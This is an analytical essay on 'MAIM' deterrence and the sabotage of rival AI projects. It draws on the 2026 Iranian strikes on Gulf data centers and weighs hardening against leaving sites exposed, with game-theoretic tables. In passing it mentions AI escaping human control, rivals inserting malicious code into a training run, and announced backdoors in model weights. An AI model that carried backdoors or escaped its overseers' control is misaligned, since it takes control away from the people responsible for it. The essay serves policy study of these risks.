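Recovery took much longer than AWS first suggested. At the end of April, Amazon expected it to take several months and still listed 37 UAE services as disrupted (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). On September 15, AWS said it could not restore data held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, adds that the loss of a second Bahrain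 zone in April took the whole region offline, and that AWS would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions using backups or data they could still reach, according to an AWS statement in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the UAE was considering underground data centers.

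### Disputed motives

An Iranian news agency said that Iran had targeted the AWS site in Bahrain to find out how such centers supported enemy forces. AWS said only that a drone had struck close to the site. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, considers it highly likely that Iran hit the two UAE sites on purpose, given that it had struck other targets in the Gulf quite accurately. It suggests that Iran may have wanted to scare off investors, interfere with military computing, disrupt daily life, or all three.

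Georgia Tech's account emphasizes convenience more. Only four of the thousands of missiles and drones Iran launched at the UAE and Bahrain hit data centers, which are large and have no air defenses of their own. Iran could have targeted the data centers deliberately but chosen them mainly because they were easy to hit. RUSI thinks Iran almost certainly did not know whether the American or Israeli military was using the data centers.

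The attack closest to sabotage of an AI project was an April 6 airstrike on a computing center at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The university blamed the United States and Israel and said the strike had destroyed servers and research data collected over decades. Staff at its AI center had spent two years training Persian-language models, and a student who worked there told Middle East Eye that most of the equipment was gone.

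Sharif's president said the attackers wanted to stop Iran from developing AI technology (Al Jazeera, *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning*). Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure at Iranian universities (The New Arab, *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system*, 2026), but staff and students denied any military connection. Even if the president was right about the motive, nothing suggests that Sharif was close to building a frontier model, so the strike was not an example of MAIM.

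### From cloud services to AI training

The Gulf strikes are good evidence that data centers are fragile. A handful of drones put large commercial sites out of service for more than six months, even though Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. But Amazon was trying to recover in a region still under threat of attack, and repairs at an American or Chinese site in peacetime might go much faster. A similar attack might also leave much of a huge AI campus running, since its chips are spread over several buildings.

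AWS's customers could move their work to another region more easily than an AI developer might. A bank needs only a small part of another region's computing power, whereas a training run on hundreds of thousands of chips needs another enormous site, which someone is probably already using. Haranas quotes Justin Copie, the head of an AWS partner company, as saying that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is. An AI developer would have less trouble protecting its data, because it can copy its models and code to other places in advance, so sabotage would be more likely to delay its project than to end it.

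The strikes are much weaker evidence of whether a government would attack in peacetime. Iran was already under heavy bombardment when it hit the data centers, so it was adding targets to an existing war. A state that bombed a training site in peacetime would start a conflict, possibly with a nuclear power, and would have to expect retaliation. Iran also did not demand that anyone stop developing AI, so its attacks did not test whether threatening a strike would work.

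The war also showed that attackers do not have to climb the escalation ladder one step at a time. The Jerusalem Post reported that an apparent cyberattack disrupted Bank Sepah and another Iranian bank the day before the strike on Bank Sepah's data center. CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* says that governments increasingly use cyber operations to prepare for attacks by air or land. An AI company that found intruders in its systems might not know whether they had come to spy, slow down its work or prepare for a more serious attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to clarify the steps in advance to prevent such misreadings, but an agreed list would not reveal an intruder's intentions.

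### AI in attack and defense

AI agents can now complete many programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The same skills help attackers find software flaws and defenders repair them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage against critical infrastructure, where operators may leave known flaws in place for years because they cannot interrupt a service or because the software's maker has gone out of business. Frequently updated software, such as a web browser, is more resilient.

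An AI project's engineers can change their training software quickly, with AI to help them check it, but they may have little control over the power network that supplies the site. AI could therefore make the training process harder to sabotage while leaving the project exposed to power outages.

The balance also depends on who has the better models. MAIM calls for sabotage when a leader is about to pull far ahead, and at that point the leader would probably have the strongest AI for defending its systems, including unreleased models. Cyberattacks might therefore be least effective when a rival most needed them, which would make physical strikes harder to avoid. The rival would still have some advantages, since it could prepare for years and would need only one weakness the defenders had missed.

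Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, which could tempt a government to try covert sabotage because it thinks it won't be identified. Better AI would help the victim recover too, by finding the fault and rewriting lost code. It would help much less with destroyed chips, which the developer could replace only as fast as factories or other owners supplied them.

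## Whether data centers should be left vulnerable

Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments not to protect their largest data centers so well that sabotage would barely delay their AI projects. They think rivals are calmer when each can stop the other's project, and that if one project were about to become impossible to stop, rivals would be tempted to attack it while they still could.

### The ABM Treaty as a model

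The argument draws on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defenses.

Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and one side builds a shield that can stop 100. The shield is nearly useless against a full attack, since 900 missiles get through. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, the shield can stop the rest. The shield is therefore most useful to a state that plans to strike first. This gives the rival a reason to build more missiles or, in a crisis, to fire before the shield is ready.

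A fortified data center could cause a similar fear, because its owner could begin an intelligence recursion there without worrying about sabotage. Suppose a rival counts a limited war as a loss of 40 and domination by the other state as a loss of 100, and that attacks on unprotected sites always work. If the site stays exposed, the rival can wait and attack only if the owner makes a bid for dominance. If the site will soon be invulnerable, waiting means accepting whatever the owner does. The rival's expected losses are:

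| Chance of a bid | Attack now | Wait, if the site stays exposed | Wait, if the site becomes invulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 8 | 20 |
| 40% | 40 | 16 | 40 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60 |

The rival does better to wait as long as the site stays exposed. If the site will become invulnerable, attacking immediately is better when the chance of a bid is above 40 percent.

This result assumes that the rival would notice a bid in time. If it would miss half of them, its loss from waiting while the site stayed exposed would be 42 (bottom row), slightly more than its loss from attacking at once. Exposure therefore reassures a rival only if the rival can also see what the project is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues add that even rumors of fortification could cause alarm, so they want states to reach formal understandings not to attempt it.

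Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses Cold War deterrence, in which peace depended on protected second-strike forces. MAIM instead depends on each side's ability to strike first at an exposed target. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM is about preemption, and say they compared it with nuclear deterrence mainly to explain it. That is a fair defense of MAIM, but it makes the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defenses a weaker reason to leave data centers unprotected.

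### Remote sites and limited security

Hendrycks and colleagues also want large data centers built far from cities, as missile silos were, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Delaney suggests also keeping them away from critical military and civilian infrastructure.

Developers are already moving data center construction to the countryside because energy is cheaper there. According to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, by two scholars at the US Naval War College, 67 percent of planned American data centers are in rural areas. These include a 7.2-gigawatt site in Montana and a campus in Utah with its own 9-gigawatt power station. But Colossus 2 is in Memphis, and the first part of a huge campus in the United Arab Emirates is under construction near an air base that hosts American troops.

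Building a data center far from where people live protects residents better than it protects the center's customers. Iran's strikes in the Gulf interrupted banking and payments, and an attack on a remote site that also served the public could do the same.

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies' information security to be able to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who would leak a model on principle, but they deliberately don't aim to stop the most capable states. Their recommendations include stricter limits on who can access the model weights and government-mandated attempts to break in. Companies could also announce, truthfully or not, that they have put backdoors in their weights, so that a thief would hesitate to use the stolen copy.

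Hendrycks and colleagues give practical reasons for not trying to secure data centers against a superpower. Doing so could take years of extreme effort. At most American AI companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and removing them would send much of that talent abroad. The remaining staff would have to move somewhere isolated. They also think such measures would make rivals more likely to escalate.

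Delaney explains that stronger security could lead rivals to use missiles instead of cyberattacks. A state that favors MAIM might therefore decline to pursue "level 5" cybersecurity, the top level of a scale for protecting AI models, so that rivals could see its projects and disrupt them with cyberattacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly describes how a state might consider firing missiles at a data center, and risk nuclear escalation, if better monitoring made covert sabotage infeasible. But the state might also give up, since many leaders who would approve a cyberattack would refuse to bomb a nuclear power.

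### The cost of going underground

Hendrycks and colleagues consider fortification impractical as well as dangerous. Nobody can currently defend a surface data center against hypersonic missiles, they say, so a state would have to build deep underground. They estimate that this would take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. The site would be difficult to cool. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and spies and hackers could still get in after it opened.

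The paper does not show how it reached these estimates, but Colossus 2 provides a rough check. It went from land clearing to 946 MW of computing hardware in about 16 months. If an underground version took three to five times as long, it would take four to nearly seven years.

Even in the faster case, an underground data center would open 32 months after a surface site begun on the same day. The record power capacity of a single site has been doubling every ten months. If that continued, the largest surface site would by then have about nine times the underground site's capacity. Hendrycks and colleagues say that enlarging an underground site to hold ten times as many chips would be prohibitively difficult, so its owner could not easily catch up.

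The cost estimate is less daunting than it was in March 2025, because surface sites have become so expensive. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, gives a cost of $30 billion for the first gigawatt of the Emirati campus. The Daily Caller News Foundation quotes Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, who valued one-gigawatt data centers at $50 billion to $75 billion. Those figures imply the following costs above ground:

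| Site | Power | At $30 billion per gigawatt | At $75 billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 0.95 GW | $28 billion | $71 billion |
| Microsoft, Wisconsin, 2028 | 2.2 GW | $66 billion | $165 billion |
| Emirati campus, as planned | 5 GW | $150 billion | $375 billion |
| Planned Texas campus | 11 GW | $330 billion | $825 billion |

These comparisons are loose because some of the power figures may include cooling while others exclude it. Still, developers are already planning surface campuses that could cost several hundred billion dollars each.

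A one-gigawatt underground site might cost less than that, because chips are no more expensive below ground. Suppose a surface site costs $50 billion, of which $30 billion pays for chips and other computing equipment. If going underground multiplied the remaining $20 billion by five, the total would be $130 billion. That is less than Amazon planned to spend in 2026, so a government that feared for its survival could probably find the money. In an AI race, the extra years of construction would be a bigger problem than the money.

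Companies in the United States, China and Europe have put data centers in old mines, bunkers and caves. A state could protect a modest project this way, but probably not one on the scale of Colossus 2.

### The case for resilience

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose nearly the opposite of deliberate exposure. They argue that the United States should make its AI ecosystem more resilient and learn to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. Their goal is for the country to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep its later options open, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

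An anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), lists hardening, redundancy and dispersal among the strategy's measures, along with a new agency for rapid responses and an intelligence center for AI. The RAND authors call the strategy relatively cheap, but the reviewer doubts this. Spare capacity and dispersed sites cost money, and engineers who work on defenses have less time to improve models.

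Mazarr proposes a similar strategy called "Resilient Equilibrium." The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its whole society for AI-related harm. It would disperse, conceal, harden and actively defend its AI facilities, and add backups, so that an attacker could never expect to escape retaliation.

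Concealment works against the rest of this plan. Mazarr wants the United States to offer transparency so that China feels safe, but China would trust hidden data centers less than visible ones. If both governments hid their sites, each would also have more trouble getting the intelligence Mazarr wants. Hardening and backups avoid this problem because neither requires hiding a data center.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher alternative, in which the United States would harden its projects, obscure their progress and commit in advance to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines, and the United States could still win the race. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends milder threats, such as sanctions and diplomatic consequences, against states that steal model weights or attack AI infrastructure. It also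 recommends that officials prepare detailed responses in secret and say less in public.

MAIM's main purpose is to stop a rival's project, and none of these plans would do that. If a rival began an intelligence recursion, the United States might keep all its data centers and still fall hopelessly behind. If the rival lost control of its AI, hardened American data centers would be little help. Mazarr accepts less protection against these dangers because he expects superintelligence to develop gradually and unevenly. Someone who expects a sudden leap has much more reason to want rival projects left vulnerable.

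### While the defenses are unfinished

When a state hardens its data centers, rivals can see the work and could still attack before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state that hardened its projects while refusing demands for transparency would confirm its hostile intentions. The anonymous reviewer makes a similar point about Rideout, warning that Beijing might see American hardening as preparation for a breakout.

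The danger of this period depends on how strong the finished defenses would be. In the earlier example, a rival had reason to attack an unfinished fortress if it put the chance of a bid above 40 percent. Suppose the finished defenses would instead stop one attack in five. A rival that waited and attacked only after a bid began would expect to lose 60, counting the war and a one-in-five chance of domination. Attacking at once would then make sense only if the rival put the chance of a bid above 67 percent. If the defenses would stop half of all attacks, the threshold would be 44 percent, close to the fortress's 40.

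Modest protection is much less provocative than an attempt at invulnerability. Satellites also cannot detect some protections, such as storing copies of a company's models at several sites or arranging to borrow chips in an emergency. These precautions give a rival no obvious deadline for attacking, but they weaken MAIM because the rival may learn only after an attack that it has gained a few weeks instead of several months.

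Wildeford and Delaney's plan seems the most dangerous on this point. A rival could see the construction but would know less about the project inside, so it might assume the worst. The threat of retaliation would have to deter it from attacking until the defenses were complete. In a later version, Delaney proposes both hardening the data centers and trying to convince China that the United States does not plan to crush it, which would help if China believed it. Delaney also notes that hardening would take time and money, possibly enough for China to catch up.

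MAIM avoids this period only if everyone keeps to the bargain. A state might secretly start building underground, or a rival might mistake an ordinary tunnel for the start of a hardened data center. The Gulf strikes, which came after Hendrycks and Khoja wrote, have also made a state's reasons for hardening more difficult to judge, because a government preparing a bid for superintelligence can now give the same explanation as one that is truthfully protecting its data centers from drones.

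### Who else benefits from weak security

Leaving a company's computers open to attack might help someone steal its model weights, even though leaving its buildings exposed to missiles would not. Hendrycks and colleagues count small pariah states among the rogue actors who must not get dangerous AI, yet the security they propose is meant to stop terrorists and insiders. A company could meet that standard and still lose its weights to North Korea, a small pariah state with skilled government hackers.

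Hendrycks and colleagues reply in part that theft by a superpower matters less than public release, which would give terrorists permanent access to a model. But theft could lead to public release. If China stole a model, the model's security would depend on Chinese officials and companies as well as American ones, and a leak from either country would be enough to make it public.

Intruders can tamper with a model as well as copy it. Delaney suggests that China might insert malicious code into an American training run, or claim to have done so, which could stop the United States from trusting the model with military work. This weakness is useful for deterrence, but a criminal could exploit it to tamper with a model that millions of people use.

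Rideout and Mazarr's plan is stronger here, since better security works against every kind of thief. The drawback is that foreign spies would learn less about what American companies were doing and might raise more false alarms. A company could reduce this drawback by guarding its weights closely while disclosing how it used its chips. Hacking is a poor way to provide this openness, because an intruder who can read a company's plans may also be close to gaining access to its models.

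### After the Gulf strikes

Governments and companies have responded to the 2026 strikes by seeking more protection. The UAE had planned a single five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, but sources told Reuters that it will now probably build a network of sites across the country, some underground, and may put the most sensitive military data inside mountains. The designs include interceptors for drones and missiles, jamming equipment and probably blast-resistant concrete. The first gigawatt will go ahead on the original site with some changes, even though Iran published a video in April threatening the site. The developer, G42, said only that work was on schedule and that it kept the details under review.

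The plan supports the paper's claim that burying the largest sites is impractical, since even a country under attack is keeping its first gigawatt above ground. It also shows that a government may disperse its data centers for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. About a week after the first strikes, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) urged governments to disperse theirs in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*. The attacks have not ended construction in the region either. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) calls it misguided to think that they ended the Gulf's AI ambitions, and the Modern War Institute reports plans for several gigawatts in Saudi Arabia and Oman.

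American measures have concentrated on drones:

- In May, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed letting operators of critical infrastructure apply for limits on drone flights above their sites, according to Venable's *FAA Releases Section 2209 Proposed Rule on Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026). Private companies currently need a government sponsor.
- In July, the Justice and Homeland Security departments issued rules on training and approved equipment for stopping drones, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports.
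- Senator Tom Cotton has introduced a bill that would let private owners of critical infrastructure use counter-drone technology against credible threats.

Ernst writes in *Drone Threat to Data Centers* that most American data-center operators have no program for dealing with drones and no legal way to bring one down. But demand for protection is growing. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* quotes a supplier who has seen "an incredible uptick" in inquiries about security, and reports that some sites use robot dogs.

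Most of these American measures are compatible with MAIM. Jamming drones may stop a terrorist but not a hypersonic missile, so China could still destroy the site. The paper has a similar goal for information security. The UAE's missile interceptors offer more protection, but probably not enough to stop an attack by a great power.

Openness about defenses has also met resistance in the United States. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, complained that the proposed flight rules would make applicants disclose their existing security measures. Companies that hesitate to describe their defenses to their own regulator are unlikely to welcome weaknesses left for China to exploit. Fink was calling for the protection of data centers when he mentioned $50 billion investments, and investors would probably object to leaving them deliberately exposed.

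Governments have accepted mutual vulnerability before, in the ABM Treaty, but that treaty bound both sides, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002. Each side would give up little today by agreeing not to put its very largest data centers underground, since building them there would delay it by years. Agreeing to leave their companies open to each other's hackers would be much harder, because those companies would bear the losses whenever other hackers got in.

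## Whether the threat would deter, and how it could lead to war

An exposed data center gives a rival a target, but MAIM also requires the owner to hold back for fear of attack. Four of the seven conditions that David Abecassis set out for MIRI concern this step. The rival must seem both able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened loss must outweigh the net gain from racing, and the owner's leaders must respond to potential losses and gains.

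### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a state is deciding whether to make a bid for superintelligence. Let *p* be the chance that sabotage stops the project, *V* the gain if the project succeeds, and *L* the investment lost if it doesn't. Let *q* be the chance that the confrontation escalates into a major war, and *E* the cost of that war. If holding back is worth zero, the state does better to race whenever

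(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* − *qE* > 0

The table uses illustrative numbers: *V* = 100, *L* = 10, *q* = 0.1 and *E* = 200. Nobody has measured any of them.

| Chance that sabotage stops the project | Expected gain | Expected lost investment | Expected cost of war | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 20 | +25 |
| 70% | 30 | 7 | 20 | +3 |
| 80% | 20 | 8 | 20 | −8 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 20 | −19 |

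Racing is no longer worthwhile once *p* exceeds (*V* − *qE*) ÷ (*V* + *L*), which is 80 ÷ 110, or about 73 percent, so a rival with a 50 percent chance of stopping the project would not deter it.

Leaders who want superintelligence more are harder to deter. If they valued success at 300 instead of 100, the threshold would be 90 percent, and at 1,000 it would be 97 percent. Abecassis notes in MIRI's essay that the MAIM proposal describes the stakes as total, with permanent security on one side and subjugation or destruction on the other. A government that accepts this description has a powerful reason both to sabotage its rival's project and to continue its own.

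Fear of losing control of the AI has the opposite effect. If leaders thought that an AI built by a successful project had an even chance of escaping human control, and counted that outcome as a loss of 200, *V* would be −50, and they would have no reason to race even without a threat. Deterrence matters most when leaders are confident they can control the AI.

The model makes the convenient assumptions that sabotage ends a project for good, that holding back has no downside, that the risk of war doesn't affect whether the rival attacks, and that a single decision-maker weighs everything. The main objections to MAIM arise when these assumptions change.

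### When sabotage only causes delay

Past cases suggest that sabotage would usually delay an AI project rather than end it. Suppose a state still expects to keep a fraction *d* of the gain after an attack. When *p* is 80 percent, the value of racing becomes −8 + 80*d*, so the state races if it expects to keep more than a tenth of the gain. If it expects to keep half, racing is worth +32.

Abecassis concludes that delay is too weak a penalty to deter a state that thinks it can achieve world dominance. Its rival would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on property unrelated to AI, or general hostilities. MAIM would then shift from denial toward punishment, which Abecassis considers much more dangerous. In the example, the rival could cancel out the gain of 32 only by raising the chance of a major war from 10 to 26 percent.

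This objection is weaker if most of the gain comes from reaching superintelligence first. A six-month delay might erase the American lead and leave *d* close to zero. But the saboteur would also have to delay any other American project close behind.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted in a March 2025 RAND essay that either country could do this. As Mazarr later summarized the essay, neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MAIM is aimed at fewer targets, because it is meant to stop only the projects closest to superintelligence. Those projects probably depend on some of the largest data centers, so a saboteur might need to disable only a handful of sites.

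Cyberattacks could reach more sites than missiles, but Abecassis points out that different organizations run those sites on different hardware. An operator that noticed malicious software spreading could also switch off the power. That would protect the chips but interrupt the work for a while, which is part of what the saboteur wanted.

### What a state loses by holding back

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argued that a state loses about as much by giving up as it would from sabotage. Either way it ends up without superintelligence, so it might as well try. In the model, sabotage leaves the state only 10 worse off than giving up, because of lost investment, compared with a possible gain of 100. Without any risk of war, racing would be worthwhile until the chance of sabotage reached 91 percent. Most of the deterrence in the example therefore comes from the fear of escalation.

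Holding back may also be worth less than zero. If a state thought that holding back would give its rival a 20 percent chance of dominating it, and counted domination as a loss of 100, holding back would be worth −20. Racing, at −8, would then be the better choice, even with an 80 percent chance of sabotage.

Under MAIM, both states face the same threat, so a state that holds back can expect its rival to hold back too. This is a good argument if both states can see each other's projects, but the threat alone won't reassure a state that suspects its rival of secret work.

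A state can also reassure its rival, for example by sharing technology or being open about its plans. In the Perry World House volume, Mueller warns that such promises have a credibility problem too, and that they work best when the benefits last only as long as the other side behaves well.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* presents a formal model with a more pessimistic result than MAIM's proponents hope for. The model begins with the United States and China playing one round of a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both to pursue sabotage. The model then adds AI-enabled "wonder weapons," repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition increases competition and instability.

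In that model, the two states sabotage each other instead of holding back, but this result depends on the model's payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, where racing alone has a lower payoff than mutual restraint, a state can do best by holding back even if it has serious doubts about its rival. Repetition often makes cooperation easier in games like this because players can punish cheating later, so RAND's finding about repetition may not apply to other versions of the race.

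### Would the rival carry out its threat?

A state may decide not to sabotage another's AI project because it fears retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call this the biggest problem with MAIM's credibility. They cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

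The model can include the rival's decision. Suppose the rival sees an even chance that the project will leave it dominated, a loss of 100. Its expected loss from waiting is then 50. An attack that would work 80 percent of the time would cut that expected loss to 10 but add the risk of a war, which would be a loss of 200.

| Chance that an attack leads to war | Rival's loss if it attacks | Rival's loss if it waits | Rival's better choice | Value of racing to the leader |
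|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 50 | Attack | +2 |
| 10% | 30 | 50 | Attack | −8 |
| 30% | 70 | 50 | Wait | +100 |

In the bottom row, war is so likely that the rival would not attack, so the leader can race safely. In the top row, the rival would attack, but the leader would race anyway and hope that the sabotage failed. The threat deters the leader only if the chance of war is between 6 and 20 percent. Relying on such a risk to keep the peace is very dangerous, and neither government could know whether the chance was within that range.

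More reliable sabotage would make deterrence much easier. If attacks worked 95 percent of the time, the leader would hold back even with no risk of war, because its expected gain of 5 would be smaller than its expected loss of 9.5. The rival could then use the mildest attack that was sure to work. MAIM therefore depends more on reliable, limited sabotage than on frightening threats, and "Superintelligence Strategy" presents it that way. The evidence that limited sabotage would be so reliable is weak.

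Covert attacks might avoid some of the danger. Mueller thinks some attacks must be subtle or ambiguous enough to carry little chance of a nuclear response. Threats of retaliation are least likely to stop an attacker that expects to stay hidden. But attacks small enough to hide may do less damage.

The two countries' nuclear policies make the threats somewhat unequal. China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and the United States has made no such promise. If China kept its promise, an American attack on Chinese data centers with conventional missiles would carry less nuclear risk than a Chinese attack on American ones. But an American president could hardly rely on that, because China might abandon the promise if its mainland were attacked.

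### Bidding with the risk of war

James Fearon's chapter in the Perry World House volume offers a way to think about such a confrontation. Before nuclear weapons, a war between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the dispute. Nuclear weapons made conflict between them more like an auction, in which each side can bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may therefore win even if its forces are weaker.

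Fearon's example is North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with that of the United States. Despite its superiority, the United States has not been able to invade North Korea safely or force it to give up its nuclear weapons.

The saboteur could be willing to escalate further than the leading state, because it believes that its survival depends on stopping the AI project. The leading state might be pursuing an advantage that it could live without. After an attack, however, the leading state would also be defending its own territory, and its government would face pressure to respond. The saboteur has to escalate first, when it may not be sure that the danger is real.

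Fearon's argument also applies to the value of winning the race. If a nuclear-armed country can resist coercion even from a state with superintelligence, the leader gains less by racing and the rival has less to fear from losing. In the model, both *V* and the rival's loss from waiting fall. This makes the race easier to deter but a threat to go to war over it less credible.

### Who responds to costs and benefits?

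The last condition for deterrence is that leaders weigh the consequences of racing, though they needn't be perfectly rational. Abecassis thinks this helps MAIM, because governments often avoid risks that look worthwhile on average. For example, a government might refuse to race if it had a 70 percent chance of losing its investment, even if the expected value were +3.

Abecassis writes that leaders might take more risks than usual if they feared a rival was about to win, faced political pressure at home, or assumed the worst because they understood so little about the technology. Wildeford and Delaney add that an American government might be unable to accept a sensible bargain with China because opponents would describe it as giving in to blackmail.

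Private companies complicate deterrence further. Abecassis suggests that a government may let its companies continue toward superintelligence because it fears that interfering would spoil its chance of winning. A company would also bear only part of the losses from a war. If it ignored those losses entirely, racing with an 80 percent chance of sabotage would be worth +12 to it, compared with −8 to the government. Beijing could therefore persuade Washington that the race was too dangerous without persuading American companies, and Washington would have to restrain them.

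Abecassis also doubts that either country is satisfied with the status quo. China wants to equal or exceed the United States in science and technology, while some Americans want AI to preserve their country's advantage. A threat is less likely to deter leaders who think that accepting the status quo would leave their country inferior.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

MAIM's name invites comparison with mutual assured destruction (MAD). Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that made MAD work and argue that MAIM lacks, or may lack, most of them.

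| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | Gradual AI progress has no comparable moment |
| Visibility | Sensors detect missiles in flight | Rivals may miss a project or misjudge its abilities |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Surviving forces | The victim can almost certainly retaliate | Unclear |
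| Effective response | The attacker can't stop the retaliation | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild |
| Control of the technology | Warheads don't launch themselves | AI might escape human control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know what would follow an attack | Governments have not adopted the idea |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on preemption, so it doesn't need many of the features that make retaliation effective. A state can stop a rival's project even if it couldn't survive a first strike and even if the rival never learns who was responsible. Secrecy might even help, because a victim that can't identify the saboteur will find it harder to retaliate.

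That answers the objections about attribution and surviving forces fairly well. The possibility of losing control of AI gives rivals another motive to attack, so it is no reason to doubt that they would. The other four features matter to preemption too. A saboteur needs to know what to attack and when, and its attack has to work. For the threat to prevent the race, the leader has to understand the danger beforehand.

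Preemption also changes which state has to act. Under MAD, each superpower could keep the peace by doing nothing, because it had to retaliate only after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, the state that wants to preserve the balance of power may have to attack the leader before the leader has harmed it, and perhaps more than once.

Wildeford and Delaney note in passing that MAIM resembles attempts to stop countries outside the five official nuclear powers from getting nuclear weapons more than it resembles the standoff between Washington and Moscow. For those countries, building a bomb is itself the red line, and governments have sometimes used force to try to stop them.

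### War after a false alarm

Mueller writes in the Perry World House volume that the AI race can cause a war only if something first gives leaders a reason to use force and they then decide that using it is a good idea. A false alarm can give them that reason, and with the error rates assumed earlier, about 70 percent of alarms about a bid for superintelligence would be false.

Nuclear warning systems have produced false alarms too. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training scenario by mistake. Officers checked the satellites and radars, saw no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. An intelligence agency that suspected a secret AI project would have no single sensor to check, but it would probably have days or weeks to investigate.

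Mueller sees strong historical evidence that wars do not begin by accident. Leaders choose them, even if they choose badly. This makes it unlikely that a false alarm would lead automatically to war, but leaders could still choose to attack because of bad information. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of mistaken intelligence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear program. A similar mistake about China would be far more dangerous, so American leaders would have a stronger reason to make sure their intelligence was right before attacking.

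Governments can also misread each other's attempts to calm a crisis. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door simulation in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

Two contributors to the Perry World House volume disagree about whether a faster race would make such mistakes more likely. Sarah Kreps expects the danger to be greatest in the period before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure of each other's abilities. A faster and more transparent race could shorten that period. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because it encourages companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument seems to depend mostly on transparency, because a fast race without it would leave governments just as unsure of each other's abilities and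 give them less time to check an alarm.

### Fear of a first strike

Each side might also attack because it expects the other to do so. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that rivals would watch each other's AI projects with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." They added that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack. That would encourage the leader to hurry and the rival to attack early.

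Unlike a nuclear first strike, an attack on a data center usually wouldn't destroy the weapons the victim needed to strike back. China could lose its largest AI sites and still have missiles that could reach American AI sites. A state that expected an attack on its data centers would therefore have less reason to strike first than one that expected to lose its nuclear forces.

Unequal dependence on AI can weaken deterrence. A country losing the AI race might gladly sacrifice its own projects to destroy the leader's. Mueller compares such an exchange of attacks to a chess player giving up a rook to capture a queen. Threatening equal damage to the rival's AI projects would not deter it, so the leader would have to threaten something the rival valued more.

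First-strike fears would be more serious if AI also endangered nuclear forces. Fearon doubts that AI could make anyone confident of disarming a well-prepared nuclear power. Such an attack would require thousands of steps to work together, and nobody could test it in advance. The defender could make it harder by using decoys or moving its weapons at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop warheads delivered another way, such as by smuggling.

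A smaller improvement could still cause trouble. Fearon expects a country that feels more exposed to take countermeasures, which can themselves be dangerous. Russia's worries about American missile defense apparently contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon thinks a planned disarming strike is unlikely. The greater risk is that in an intense crisis, or at the start of a war, both sides fear losing their weapons if they wait.

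AI could also make attackers more cautious. Commanders who suspect that hackers have penetrated their systems may lose confidence that a complicated operation will work. Fearon thinks this would slightly favor peace if both sides are about equally exposed. It would not help if only one side could find and remove the intruders.

### Preventive war by a state that is falling behind

A state that expects to become weaker than a rival can have a reason to attack now, even without a false alarm or fear of an imminent strike. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the rising rival can't credibly promise not to use its future power.

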